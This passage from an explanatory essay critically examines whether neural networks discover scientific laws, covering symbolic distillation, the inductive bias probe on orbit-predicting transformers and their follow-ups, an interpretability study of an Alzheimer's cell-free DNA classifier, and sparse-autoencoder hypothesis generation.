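The strongest reason to doubt that these methods discover much is that people have already built much of the answer into the network. In the 2020 tests, networks yielded all eight force laws when their messages had the right number of components, but none when the messages were unrestricted. Lemos and colleagues supplied two of Newton's three laws of motion before recovering the law of gravity, and *SymTorch* notes that a transformer trained on orbits without such assumptions predicted well but did not yield Newton's law. Some of *SymTorch*'s own successes started with even more of the answer. It recovered exact formulas for how heat spreads and waves travel from only ten data points, but the training had penalised any departure from the known heat and wave equations, so the search only had to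 find their solutions.

Nobody could have built the dark matter formula into the network, because nobody had it, which is a good reply to the objection that the method can only return what researchers put in. Training and the search produced both the distance beyond which neighbours no longer contribute and the place of the halo's own mass in the denominator.

But even here, the network's structure determined much of the outcome. It required the prediction to depend on a sum over neighbours, combined afterwards with the halo's own properties. The handwritten formula already had that form, and the search filled in two short functions within it. That is a real result, comparable to finding a better curve for a relation astronomers already expected, but a much smaller one than finding out which quantities interact.

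Some newer methods try to fix less of the structure in advance. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* searches for a structure, but only among the usual kinds of graph network, and acknowledges that a formula cannot recover interactions that its teacher network cannot express. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) starts with a network that has no built-in split and uses its derivatives to detect whether the function separates into simpler parts. For instance, if $f(x,y) = g(x) + h(y)$, the slope in $x$ does not change with $y$, and this can be checked on the trained network. A method like this could discover that contributions add up, which Cranmer and colleagues had to assume.

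## Planetary orbits in a transformer: good predictions without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where the planets would be, but not to explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that applies to anything with mass. Lemos and colleagues recovered that law from a graph network with much of Newton's mechanics built in. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer with no physics built in would also learn Newton's law from predicting orbits.

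The data came from simulations of 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The simulations left out the slight pull of the planets on one another, and the positions of the bodies were recorded at regular intervals of a week or six months. Each coordinate was assigned to one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and each bin was treated as a word, or token. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

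### The inductive bias probe

Such accurate predictions are compatible with Newton's law, but also with Kepler's ellipses or a large collection of special cases. Vafa and colleagues' test, the inductive bias probe, relies on the fact that a few examples never determine a rule completely. How a network fills the gaps depends on its inductive bias, so a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should fill them with functions of Newtonian quantities. The test has four steps:

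1. The researcher chooses a theory that assigns every input to a state. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the position on the board. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. The researcher invents many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the state. If there are finitely many states, a coin flip can give each state the answer 0 or 1.
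3. The researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each task, which means training it a little further on the new examples. Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
4. All the copies receive the same new inputs, and the researcher compares their answers on pairs of inputs.

In Vafa and colleagues' simplest example, which they call a lattice, a point starts at position 1 and moves along a line of five positions. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. If the network generalises by position, each fine-tuned copy should give these two sequences the same answer, and should often give different answers for sequences that end at different positions.

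Two measures capture this. Let $\hat m_D$ be the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(X)$ be the state of input $X$. Then

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\left[\hat m_D(X) = \hat m_D(X') \mid \phi(X) = \phi(X')\right]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\left[\hat m_D(X) = \hat m_D(X') \mid \phi(X) \neq \phi(X')\right]$$

where the probabilities run over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them. A network that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so one needs both. Coin flips give two different states the same answer half the time, so even an ideal network would have a raw D-IB of only about 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

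Unlike an ordinary probe, the inductive bias probe changes the network's weights and tests how it learns. The two kinds of probe can disagree, because a network may represent a state without relying on it when it learns something new. The inductive bias probe also doesn't depend on how the researcher labels a state. Linear probes gave opposite results on Othello-GPT depending on whether the labels were colours or owners, but the inductive bias probe depends only on which games lead to the same position. Like an ordinary probe, though, it can test only a theory that someone has already proposed.

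Orbital states are continuous, so Vafa and colleagues compared distances between answers. Each task was a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state. If a model given the true state produced similar answers for two inputs, the transformer should have done so too, but it often didn't. It gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

### Othello and the lattice

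Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on the lattice and on Othello. The table shows their results for transformers. The "untrained" rows are for networks that started the small tasks from random weights.

| Task | Transformer | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice with five positions | Untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| | Trained | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello | Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
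| | Trained | 0.703 | 0.624 |

The trained transformer's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time on the lattice and 99.9% of the time in Othello. Learning to predict Othello moves lowered its D-IB and did not raise its R-IB. Some older kinds of network did better on the lattice, where an LSTM had an R-IB of 0.782 and a D-IB of 0.921.

Different Othello boards can allow exactly the same moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of such boards, compared with 0.625 for pairs that allow different moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often got discs wrong but still drew a board with the correct legal moves. They suggest that networks trained to predict the next move group boards by their legal moves, because that is all the training task requires.

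Training still helped with at least one other task. The trained transformer could say whether Black or White had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. So it had learned something about the board that helped with a natural question, even though its R-IB and D-IB were no better than the untrained network's. Across the different kinds of network, though, higher scores on the inductive bias probe went with better results on such tasks.

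### Five wrong laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the orbit transformer to predict the force itself. They first used the eight planets of our solar system, giving the transformer the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor, even though the force is always directed towards the Sun.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They took its predictions at 1,000 points and used PySR to look for a formula in the planet's mass $m_1$, the star's mass $m_2$ and the distance $r$. They did this for five samples of points, which they call galaxies. The true law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$, and the search had the operations to write it. It returned a different formula for each sample. Two of them amount to

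$$F \propto \frac{r}{1+m_2\,r}\left(1.45+\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)$$

$$F \propto \cos\left(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\right)$$

In the first formula, the factor with the sines fluctuates between 0.45 and 2.45. Apart from that factor, the force grows with distance and shrinks as the star gets heavier, both the opposite of Newton's law. The second formula is nearly constant. The simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if $m_1$ is in solar masses, the formula gives 0.5403 for all of them.

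As a control, Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on a simple model that received the true state. This model predicted the force at a new point from the two most similar points in the training data. The search returned Newton's law for all five samples.

They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each galaxy. But according to their appendix, the galaxies are random samples from one test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. A network that follows one rule, even a strange one, should yield roughly the same formula from each sample. The differences between the formulas suggest instead that no short formula fitted the network's predictions well, so the search picked up chance features of each sample. The published table doesn't show how closely each formula matches the network's predictions, which would help to settle this.

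The control model also had an advantage because it received the masses directly. The simulated planets' masses ranged over a factor of 10,000, and, as with the small moons in Lemos and colleagues' data, positions carry almost no information about a planet's own mass $m_1$. The transformer could infer a test planet's mass only from two labeled forces that Vafa and colleagues had included in its training data for each test system. If the network failed to retain those two values, it would have lacked the mass even if it had learned Newton's law.

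However, missing masses can't be the whole explanation. In the solar system test, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses orbiting their common centre, where both masses can be inferred from the positions. The search then returned a simpler but still incorrect law, $F \propto m_1/e^r$.

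### Ellipses and forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to design choices in the transformer, beginning with the 7,000 tokens. Each bin's token starts as a random vector, so before training, the vectors for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from examples which bins are close together.

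Liu and colleagues tested how well the transformer released by Vafa and colleagues had learned a map of space by fitting a linear probe to its token vectors. The probe recovered each coordinate with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. If all the bins are weighted equally, that corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, roughly twice Jupiter's distance from the Sun. In the probe's output, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't compute a force that depends on distance without a good map of space.

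That goes a little too far. The network predicted positions far more accurately than 11 AU, so it must have kept precise positions in some form, and a linear probe on the token vectors says nothing about what later layers compute from them. Liu and colleagues accept that the map could be nonlinear, but show that a good linear one is possible. In a simpler task with $V$ tokens and $D$ training examples, they found

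$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

so twice as many tokens require about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Using the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that a network forecasting many steps ahead uses its own predictions as input, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the Sun or flies off. Tokens limit this by rounding each prediction to the nearest bin. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to correct small errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat tokens at every training set size they tried.

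The resulting network predicted orbits well but still did not represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues therefore varied its context length, the number of past positions it can use. They fitted linear probes for the force and for quantities that describe an ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes.

| Context length | $R^2$ for ellipse quantities | $R^2$ for force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
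| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |

A network with a long context can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it has to work more locally. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's second law gives

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration. The first two terms are a weighted sum of the inputs, so the acceleration is the only part that takes real computation, and it is proportional to the force.

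The networks with longer contexts made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Choosing the most accurate network would therefore have meant choosing a less Newtonian one. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu compares this curve fitting to catching a ball. People extend the curve of the ball's flight without solving Newton's equations, and several descriptions can work equally well when there is only one kind of motion to predict. Liu expects that more varied training, including chaotic motion, which follows no simple curve, would favour Newton's description.

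The table shows which quantities are easy to read, but not which ones the networks use, because Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the representations. Even the lower scores are about 0.9, so both networks contain much of both descriptions. They also used the same star in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's current position, and a wide layer can make almost any smooth function of position readable to a linear probe. But both networks received the current position, so the difference between 0.9 and 0.999 reflects what they learned to compute from it.

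The results do not establish that Vafa and colleagues' transformer was fitting ellipses, because the evidence for ellipses comes from new networks with continuous coordinates, trained on simpler data. Liu and colleagues also chose their probe targets in advance and did not extract an equation.

### Reading the force without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may have destroyed what Vafa and colleagues were looking for. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force from the network, on 50 sets of systems unlike those in its training data.

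| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

A simple probe could read the force fairly well from the frozen network, but a fully fine-tuned copy could hardly predict it. In the layers that fine-tuning changed most, individual neurons became less closely correlated with the planet's speed and its distance from the star, while their correlations with mass didn't change. Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. They argue that with so little variety, the network could reduce its error by using shortcuts that don't work elsewhere.

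Their explanation fits the solar system test, which had only one star. It fits the search for a force law less well, because Vafa and colleagues report fine-tuning on systems whose stars had between half and five times the Sun's mass.

Internò and colleagues also ran an equation search on the frozen probe's output. It returned

$$F \approx P(r, m_2) + \frac{1}{r^2}$$

where $P$ is a leftover expression that they treat as noise. The inverse square is there, which is a clear improvement on nested cosines. But Newton's law multiplies the inverse square by both masses, whereas here it stands alone and something else has to be added. The probe had also learned from true forces, so some of the formula may reflect the probe's training. Their comparison includes raw positions but no untrained copy of the network.

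Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted poorly, and a frozen probe's estimates of the energy had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, presumably because the network had learned the energy from the new examples.

Vafa and colleagues could reply that they meant to measure how a network behaves when people adapt it to new tasks, since that is how people use such networks. If a little further training is enough to erase the network's information about the force, then the network had no strong tendency to use it. This reply is fair and makes the two findings compatible, but it also means that a failed inductive bias probe isn't evidence that the information was missing.

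Another of Vafa and colleagues' experiments shows that a language model can have learned a law and still fail to apply it. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other points were poor. Newton's law appeared many times in the text used to train these models, and any of them could have reproduced it when prompted.

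### Adding physics during training

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the 7,000 tokens and tried adding physics at different points. In one version, the transformer also had to predict each planet's angular momentum during training. Angular momentum depends on a planet's mass, distance and sideways speed, and stays constant along an orbit. The researchers did not use this extra output to forecast new positions, but the average squared error of the forecasts still fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU².

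One bad run accounts for much of the higher figure, but the version with angular momentum did better in all five pairs of runs in a larger comparison. It is less clear why angular momentum helped. Replacing it with a quantity that does not stay constant raised the average error to 2.02, but angular momentum gave better forecasts in only three of five runs. Training the network to predict forces did not help on average either.

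Another version added a component that computes with the distances and relative motions between bodies, much like the messages in a graph network. Its error was 0.06 AU², compared with 0.20 AU² for a similar network without the component. But all the training systems had a single planet, and with four planets the error rose to about 50,000 AU², compared with 104 AU² for the network without the component. The added component improved predictions for single-planet systems, but the network had not learned a rule that carried over to systems with more planets.

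Better forecasts also didn't make the physics easier to recover with probes. Christou and colleagues fitted linear probes for acceleration to four of their frozen networks, all of which had forecast better on average than the plain transformer. The probes' errors were about 99% as large as the error from always guessing zero. By contrast, Internò and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.91, but the two studies used different networks, training data and target quantities, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

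Fine-tuning gave somewhat better results. With 25 labeled forces per orbit, the plain transformer averaged a direction score of 0.34, where 1 means exactly the right direction. The best version scored 0.54. It used positions relative to the star and had also been trained to predict how its representation of each planet would change from one time step to the next. Its score comes from a single training run and is still well below 1, even though the correct force always points at the star.

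Christou and colleagues conclude that physics is most useful when it helps produce the prediction. They also trained networks on images of pendulums and other mechanical systems. Learning equations of motion alongside the image predictor did not change its forecasts at all. When the learned equations produced the forecast, the average error in a simple pendulum's angle fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

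### What a nonsensical equation can mean

When an equation search returns nested cosines, the search itself may have failed. One can test this by running the same search on predictions that do follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues did this and recovered the law, but the predictions they used were nearly exact. A stricter test would add errors as large as the transformer's to the true forces, then run the search again. If the search no longer finds the law, the strange formulas reveal little about the network.

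Alternatively, the network may have represented the force, and fine-tuning either erased that representation or failed to bring it out. Distinguishing these cases from a network that never represented the force requires probing the same network before and after fine-tuning, with an untrained copy as a baseline. Internò and colleagues did most of this. Their results suggest that fine-tuning accounts for a good part of the failure, though even without it they recovered only part of Newton's law.

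If the search works on noisy forces and no probe finds the force in the frozen network, the network probably has no compact force law. It may still follow another compact rule, such as continuing an ellipse, or it may rely on many local rules, as Othello-GPT seems to. One could test for ellipse fitting by giving a planet a sudden push halfway through a sequence. A network that computes forces from the last two positions should predict the new orbit correctly almost at once, while one that fits an ellipse to the whole sequence would keep making errors for many steps, because most of the points it fits would still come from the old orbit.

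## An Alzheimer's blood test: from a network's features to a small classifier

Vafa and colleagues could compare the orbit transformer's formulas with Newton's law. Nobody has a similarly established account of how Alzheimer's disease changes the DNA in a person's blood, so a description extracted from a network could be new to medicine but would be much harder to check.

Until recently, doctors needed an expensive PET scan or a spinal tap to confirm the amyloid plaques in the brain that mark Alzheimer's. The US drug regulator cleared the first diagnostic blood test for the disease in May 2025 and had cleared four by September 2026, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). The first test measures the ratio of two proteins.

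Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for biology, looks at DNA instead. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood, called cell-free DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes, which shield it from the enzymes that cut it up. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* gives the most common fragment length as about 167 base pairs (the letters of DNA), with 147 around the spool and 20 in the link to the next. Fragments also carry methyl groups, small chemical tags that help to switch genes on and off. The pattern of tags differs between cell types, so it gives a clue to where a fragment came from.

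Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) presented Prima Mente's network, Pleiades, in *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*. The largest version has 7 billion weights. Pleiades works much like a language model, but its tokens are the letters of DNA and a mark for a methyl group. It learned from 1.9 trillion tokens. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente trained a second network on top of Pleiades. This network uses a chosen set of genome regions where methylation differs between cell types that matter in the disease. It merges the representations of a person's DNA fragments into one for each region, merges those into one for the whole person, and predicts whether the person has Alzheimer's.

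The training data came from an Oxford University study and contained over 30 billion fragments, but from only 81 people. About half had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's, and they were similar in age and sex to the rest. The test data came from 25 people in OPTIMA, another Oxford study. They differed from the training group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

### Features that follow fragment length

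Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with Prima Mente to find out which signals the disease classifier was using. They published the results in January 2026 in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (a biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease).

The researchers first probed the last layer of Pleiades, which provides the disease classifier's input. From the representation of a single fragment, the probes accurately recovered its length and methylation, but they recovered less about its place in the genome. The first two results are unsurprising because Pleiades receives a fragment letter by letter, so the length is roughly the number of tokens in the input, and the methyl groups are tokens too. A probe might recover both from an untrained copy of the network, but Goodfire doesn't mention testing this.

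To find out which signals the classifier relied on, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, using cell-free DNA from Pleiades's original training data. They then ranked its features by gradient attribution. In its usual form, this method gives feature $k$ the score

$$a_k = z_k\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_k}$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activity and $s$ is the classifier's output. The derivative is the rate at which the output changes as the feature becomes more active. Multiplying it by the activity estimates how much the output would change if someone switched the feature off. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

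This is better evidence that the network uses the features than a probe's score is, but it is still an estimate, because a gradient describes only very small changes. Switching the features off would be a more direct test. According to *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a customer story on Goodfire's website, the researchers removed the main signals to look for weaker ones behind them, but the company gives no figures for this.

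*Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on these fragments, reports that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter. Some of the nine features could therefore be responding to methylation as well as length.

Goodfire also examined how the representations change with fragment length. Along their three main directions of variation, the representations form a U-shaped curve that runs smoothly from short fragments to long ones. Goodfire measured how sharply the curve bends at each length and found special points at 147 and 167 base pairs, the lengths without and with the link between spools. They suggest that Pleiades uses extra capacity to represent these lengths. Goodfire describes the bend at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so it isn't clear what is special about that length. A network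 trained to predict cell-free DNA would benefit from representing the most common lengths precisely, whether or not they are related to Alzheimer's.

### Eleven measurements out of 2,478

The researchers then built a classifier that people can read. For each of 354 regions, they computed seven summaries of a person's fragment lengths, such as the mean, the median and the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a spool. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements.

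They replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions. Suppose the average fragment lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 171, so their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. If something in the laboratory trims five letters from every fragment, the averages fall to 155, 160 and 166, but the ranks stay the same. Ranking removes any distortion that affects all regions equally. It also changes the hypothesis, because the classifier can no longer detect whether a person's fragments are short overall, only whether they are short in some regions compared with others.

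To choose among the candidates, the researchers used bootstrapping. Each bootstrap draws 81 people at random from the original 81, allowing repeats, so some people appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The researchers repeated their selection on 100 such samples and kept the measurements that it picked in at least 90 of them. Eleven survived. A logistic regression combines these into a probability of Alzheimer's,

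$$p = \sigma\left(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{11}x_{11}\right)$$

where each $x$ is a rank, each $w$ is a fixed weight, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. With only 12 constants, it is a transparent model that anyone could work through with a pocket calculator.

Bootstrapping filters out measurements that score well only because of a few unusual people. It offers much less protection against coincidences in the group as a whole, because every bootstrap sample is drawn from the same 81 people. Even if all 2,478 measurements were useless, chance alone would be expected to give about 50 of them an AUROC of at least 0.65 or at most 0.35 for separating patients from controls. An AUROC of 0.35 is as useful as 0.65, since the prediction can be reversed. The best of these chance results would tend to rank highest in most of the bootstraps. The strong score that Goodfire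 reports on the training group is therefore weak evidence, and the case for the classifier depends on the results from the 25 people from OPTIMA.

Some genes near the informative regions are known risk genes for Alzheimer's, but Prima Mente had chosen the regions for their relevance to the disease, so any selection from them might well have turned up a few such genes. Goodfire doesn't claim that the informative regions control these genes and calls for further work to find out whether they do.

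### Scores on 25 people

For comparison, Goodfire applied the same selection procedure to two other kinds of measurement. One was the methylation in each region. The other was an estimate, based on methylation, of how many of a region's fragments came from a given type of cell.

| Measurements | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
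| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |
| Final classifier, tested on Parkinson's disease | 0.51 | 0.41–0.62 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, though the bottom of its interval is not far above 0.5. It is less certain that it did better than methylation. Their intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79, and if the two scores are treated as independent, the gap between them is only about 1.4 standard errors. The two classifiers may still differ in accuracy, and directly comparing their answers for the same 25 people would be a more sensitive test, but Goodfire doesn't report one.

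The gain from combining measurements is smaller still. Suppose that 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's and 13 didn't. That gives 156 patient-control pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 means that the classifier ranks about 122 of them correctly. Moving a single patient from the bottom of the ranking to the top would make 13 more pairs correct and raise the AUROC by 0.08, so the difference between 0.78 and 0.84 could come from one person.

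Goodfire's claim that length "generalizes better" than earlier kinds of biomarker is also based on Goodfire's own versions of those biomarkers. In *Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiles Enable Disease-Specific Detection*, Pollard, Saito and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on methylation maps of six nervous-system cell types. Goodfire cites this work but did not run those classifiers on the OPTIMA samples. A weak result for methylation is still plausible. *Plasma cell-free DNA methylation marks for episodic memory impairment*, a 2020 pilot study of Finnish twins, found no significant link between methylation in cell-free DNA and memory, though its method covered only a small part of the genome.

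The sharpest contrast in the table is with Parkinson's disease, where the final classifier did no better than chance. The top of its interval for Parkinson's, 0.62, is below the bottom of every combined classifier's interval for Alzheimer's. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's and might help to tell the two diseases apart. Testing whether it can do so would require comparing Alzheimer's patients directly with Parkinson's patients. One would also expect a score near chance if the classifier had picked up some peculiarity in how the Alzheimer's studies recruited people or handled their blood.

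### Fitting the network or fitting the diagnoses

Goodfire describes the small classifier as distilled from Pleiades, but doesn't say whether the regression learned to predict the network's outputs, as a distilled student would, or the doctors' diagnoses. Its description fits training on the diagnoses, because the researchers kept measurements with "consistent discriminative power" and judged the result by how well it separated patients from controls. They don't mention the network's outputs as a target or report the classifier's fidelity to the network.

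If so, the regression tests a hypothesis that the researchers drew from the network, rather than being a distilled copy of it. Once they had chosen which ranges of fragment length to measure, they could have obtained the same 11 measurements without Pleiades.

If a regression fitted to the network's outputs agreed with the network on 24 of the 25 people, that would be good evidence that 11 length measurements are enough to imitate the network, even if the network was often wrong about who had Alzheimer's. But a regression fitted to diagnoses could reach 0.78 even if the network ignored length altogether, so its score is evidence about Alzheimer's disease, not about Pleiades. The only evidence that the network relies on length is the attribution to the nine features.

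It is also unclear how closely the small classifier matches the full network's performance, because Goodfire's account gives no score for the full network on the same 25 people. Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146*, a newsletter item on the study, quotes an AUROC of 0.82 from the original Pleiades preprint without naming the group of people it came from. It describes the combined classifier's 0.84 as approaching the full network's performance, but the two numbers are comparable only if they come from the same people. The biotechnology magazine GEN reported a "success rate" of 89% for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's together, rising to 97% when Prima Mente added protein measurements. These figures don't settle the question either, because a success rate is not an AUROC and they cover two diseases.

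Prima Mente and Goodfire could test more directly whether the network relies on fragment length. A blood sample contains millions of fragments, so they could choose a subset of each person's fragments that gives everyone the same mix of lengths in every region, then run the full network on those subsets. If the network relies on length, its accuracy should fall sharply. They could then repeat the experiment with subsets matched for methylation, which should reduce accuracy less.

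Goodfire puts most weight on a more modest claim, which it calls "hypothesis triage". Many properties of DNA might change in Alzheimer's, and laboratory time is expensive, so a network that helps researchers find the promising ones is useful even if it proves nothing. This one did change the researchers' minds, since they had expected methylation to dominate. But a researcher who tried the main properties of cell-free DNA one at a time would have come to fragment length quickly. Liu and colleagues' review of the field traces the use of fragment length back to a 2012 patent, which described shorter fragments in people with cancer, and sequencing often yields the lengths anyway. Triage would be far more useful where there are too many candidates to work through.

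### Biology or sample handling

Goodfire warns that its methods show which features a network's output depends on, but not whether those features come from the disease itself or from how the data were collected. For example, patients' fragments might differ in length because of the disease, or because of some other difference between the patients and the controls.

The type of collection tube, the time before processing and the way a sample is frozen can all alter cell-free DNA, according to Liu and colleagues' review, so any of them could be that something else. Meals could be too. The review describes a study of healthy people in which the share of short fragments rose within 30 minutes of eating and had shifted in the opposite direction after two hours. If clinics tended to take patients' blood before breakfast and volunteers' blood after it, a classifier could learn to separate the two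 groups by whether they had eaten.

Ranking the regions helps only with distortions that affect every region equally. Blood that stands too long in some common tubes, for example, gains DNA from white blood cells. This extra DNA could change the lengths more in some regions than in others, and ranking would not correct that.

The result on OPTIMA is somewhat reassuring, because an accident of one laboratory's procedures is unlikely to recur in a second study. But it can't rule out differences between patients and controls that occur in both studies. For example, Alzheimer's patients in both may have taken the same medicines or eaten less. Age is another possible confounder. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, which covers 1,446 people, found that the distribution of fragment sizes changes as people get older. Patients and controls in the training group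 were of similar age, so the classifier probably did not learn to detect age. Goodfire doesn't say whether ages were also similar in OPTIMA, where an age gap could have raised or lowered the test score.

### Earlier reports and later tests

Fragment length had already been linked to Alzheimer's when Goodfire presented it as a novel class of biomarker for the disease. Goodfire writes that earlier literature had tied Alzheimer's to methylation but not to length, but a review by Liu and colleagues, published some months earlier, describes an exploratory study that compared Alzheimer's patients with healthy older people. The total amount of cell-free DNA was similar, but the patients had significantly less of it at about 166 and 500 base pairs, the lengths typical of one spool and of three. There was also a hint from ALS, another disease of the nervous system, in a conference-style poster (Heuer,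 2024) that showed a higher peak at around 150 base pairs in patients than in controls.

The exploratory study looked at the overall profile of lengths, which the ranking in Goodfire's classifier largely discards. So the pattern across regions appears to be new, as does testing it on a second group of people. This is a narrower advance than a new class of biomarker, and it is hard to reconcile with *Life Sciences*, a later page on Goodfire's website, which calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model. The original write-up's description, "early proof-of-concept", better reflects the strength of the evidence.

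In January 2026 Goodfire said that validation in larger groups was under way, and in its customer story it promises a further publication. No results seem to have appeared by early December. Prima Mente is running a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 sites in the UK, but GEN describes it as a study of Pleiades, not of the 11 measurements. The company has also turned to bigger networks. It plans to exceed 100 billion weights, according to *Scaling Pleiades*, an article by Nebius, which supplies its computing power.

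Independent researchers have begun to study fragment patterns in much larger groups. Medina, Vulpescu and colleagues examined 1,576 people, some with neurodegenerative conditions, in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis* (2026). But they mainly aimed to detect liver disease, and they did not test Goodfire's classifier.

A useful test could be smaller than that. By a standard formula, estimating an AUROC of 0.78 to within 0.05 either way would take about 330 people, half of them patients. Replication is easier in medical imaging, because hospitals hold far more CT scans than that, but here each person has to give blood for sequencing and have a reliable diagnosis. The researchers would also need to fix the 11 measurements and their weights beforehand, and record when each person last ate.

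## Features found without labels: CT scans and text

Probes are limited to properties that people have labeled. In the Alzheimer's study, the researchers also checked which features mattered among those a sparse autoencoder had found without labels. Others have developed this approach into a general method: extract many features, keep those that predict an outcome, and name them last. This method needs labels only for the outcome, such as whether a patient later fell ill.

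### Headlines, reviews and speeches

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, worked out the method for texts that come with an outcome, such as news headlines and their clicks. It has three steps:

1. An existing language model turns each text into an embedding, a representation of the whole text with 1,536 numbers. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings, allowing only a fixed number of features to be active in any one text.
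2. A regression predicts the outcomes $y$ from the features' activities $Z$, with an L1 penalty on the weights $\beta$:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

   The researchers adjust $\lambda$ until the number of features with a non-zero weight equals the number of hypotheses they want, for example 20.

3. For each remaining feature, the language model GPT-4o reads ten texts in which the feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active. It proposes a phrase that fits only the strong group, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". After three attempts, the researchers keep the phrase that best matches the feature's activity on 200 other texts.

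The final test doesn't need the autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, marks whether each phrase applies to each new text, and the researchers check whether these marks predict the outcome. The aim is to learn about headlines, so it doesn't matter here whether the embedding model itself relies on surprise.

Movva and colleagues also prove that a good phrase for a predictive feature must itself be predictive. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts in which a feature is active and all other texts, and let $S(\hat Z)$ be the same difference for texts that match the phrase. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then

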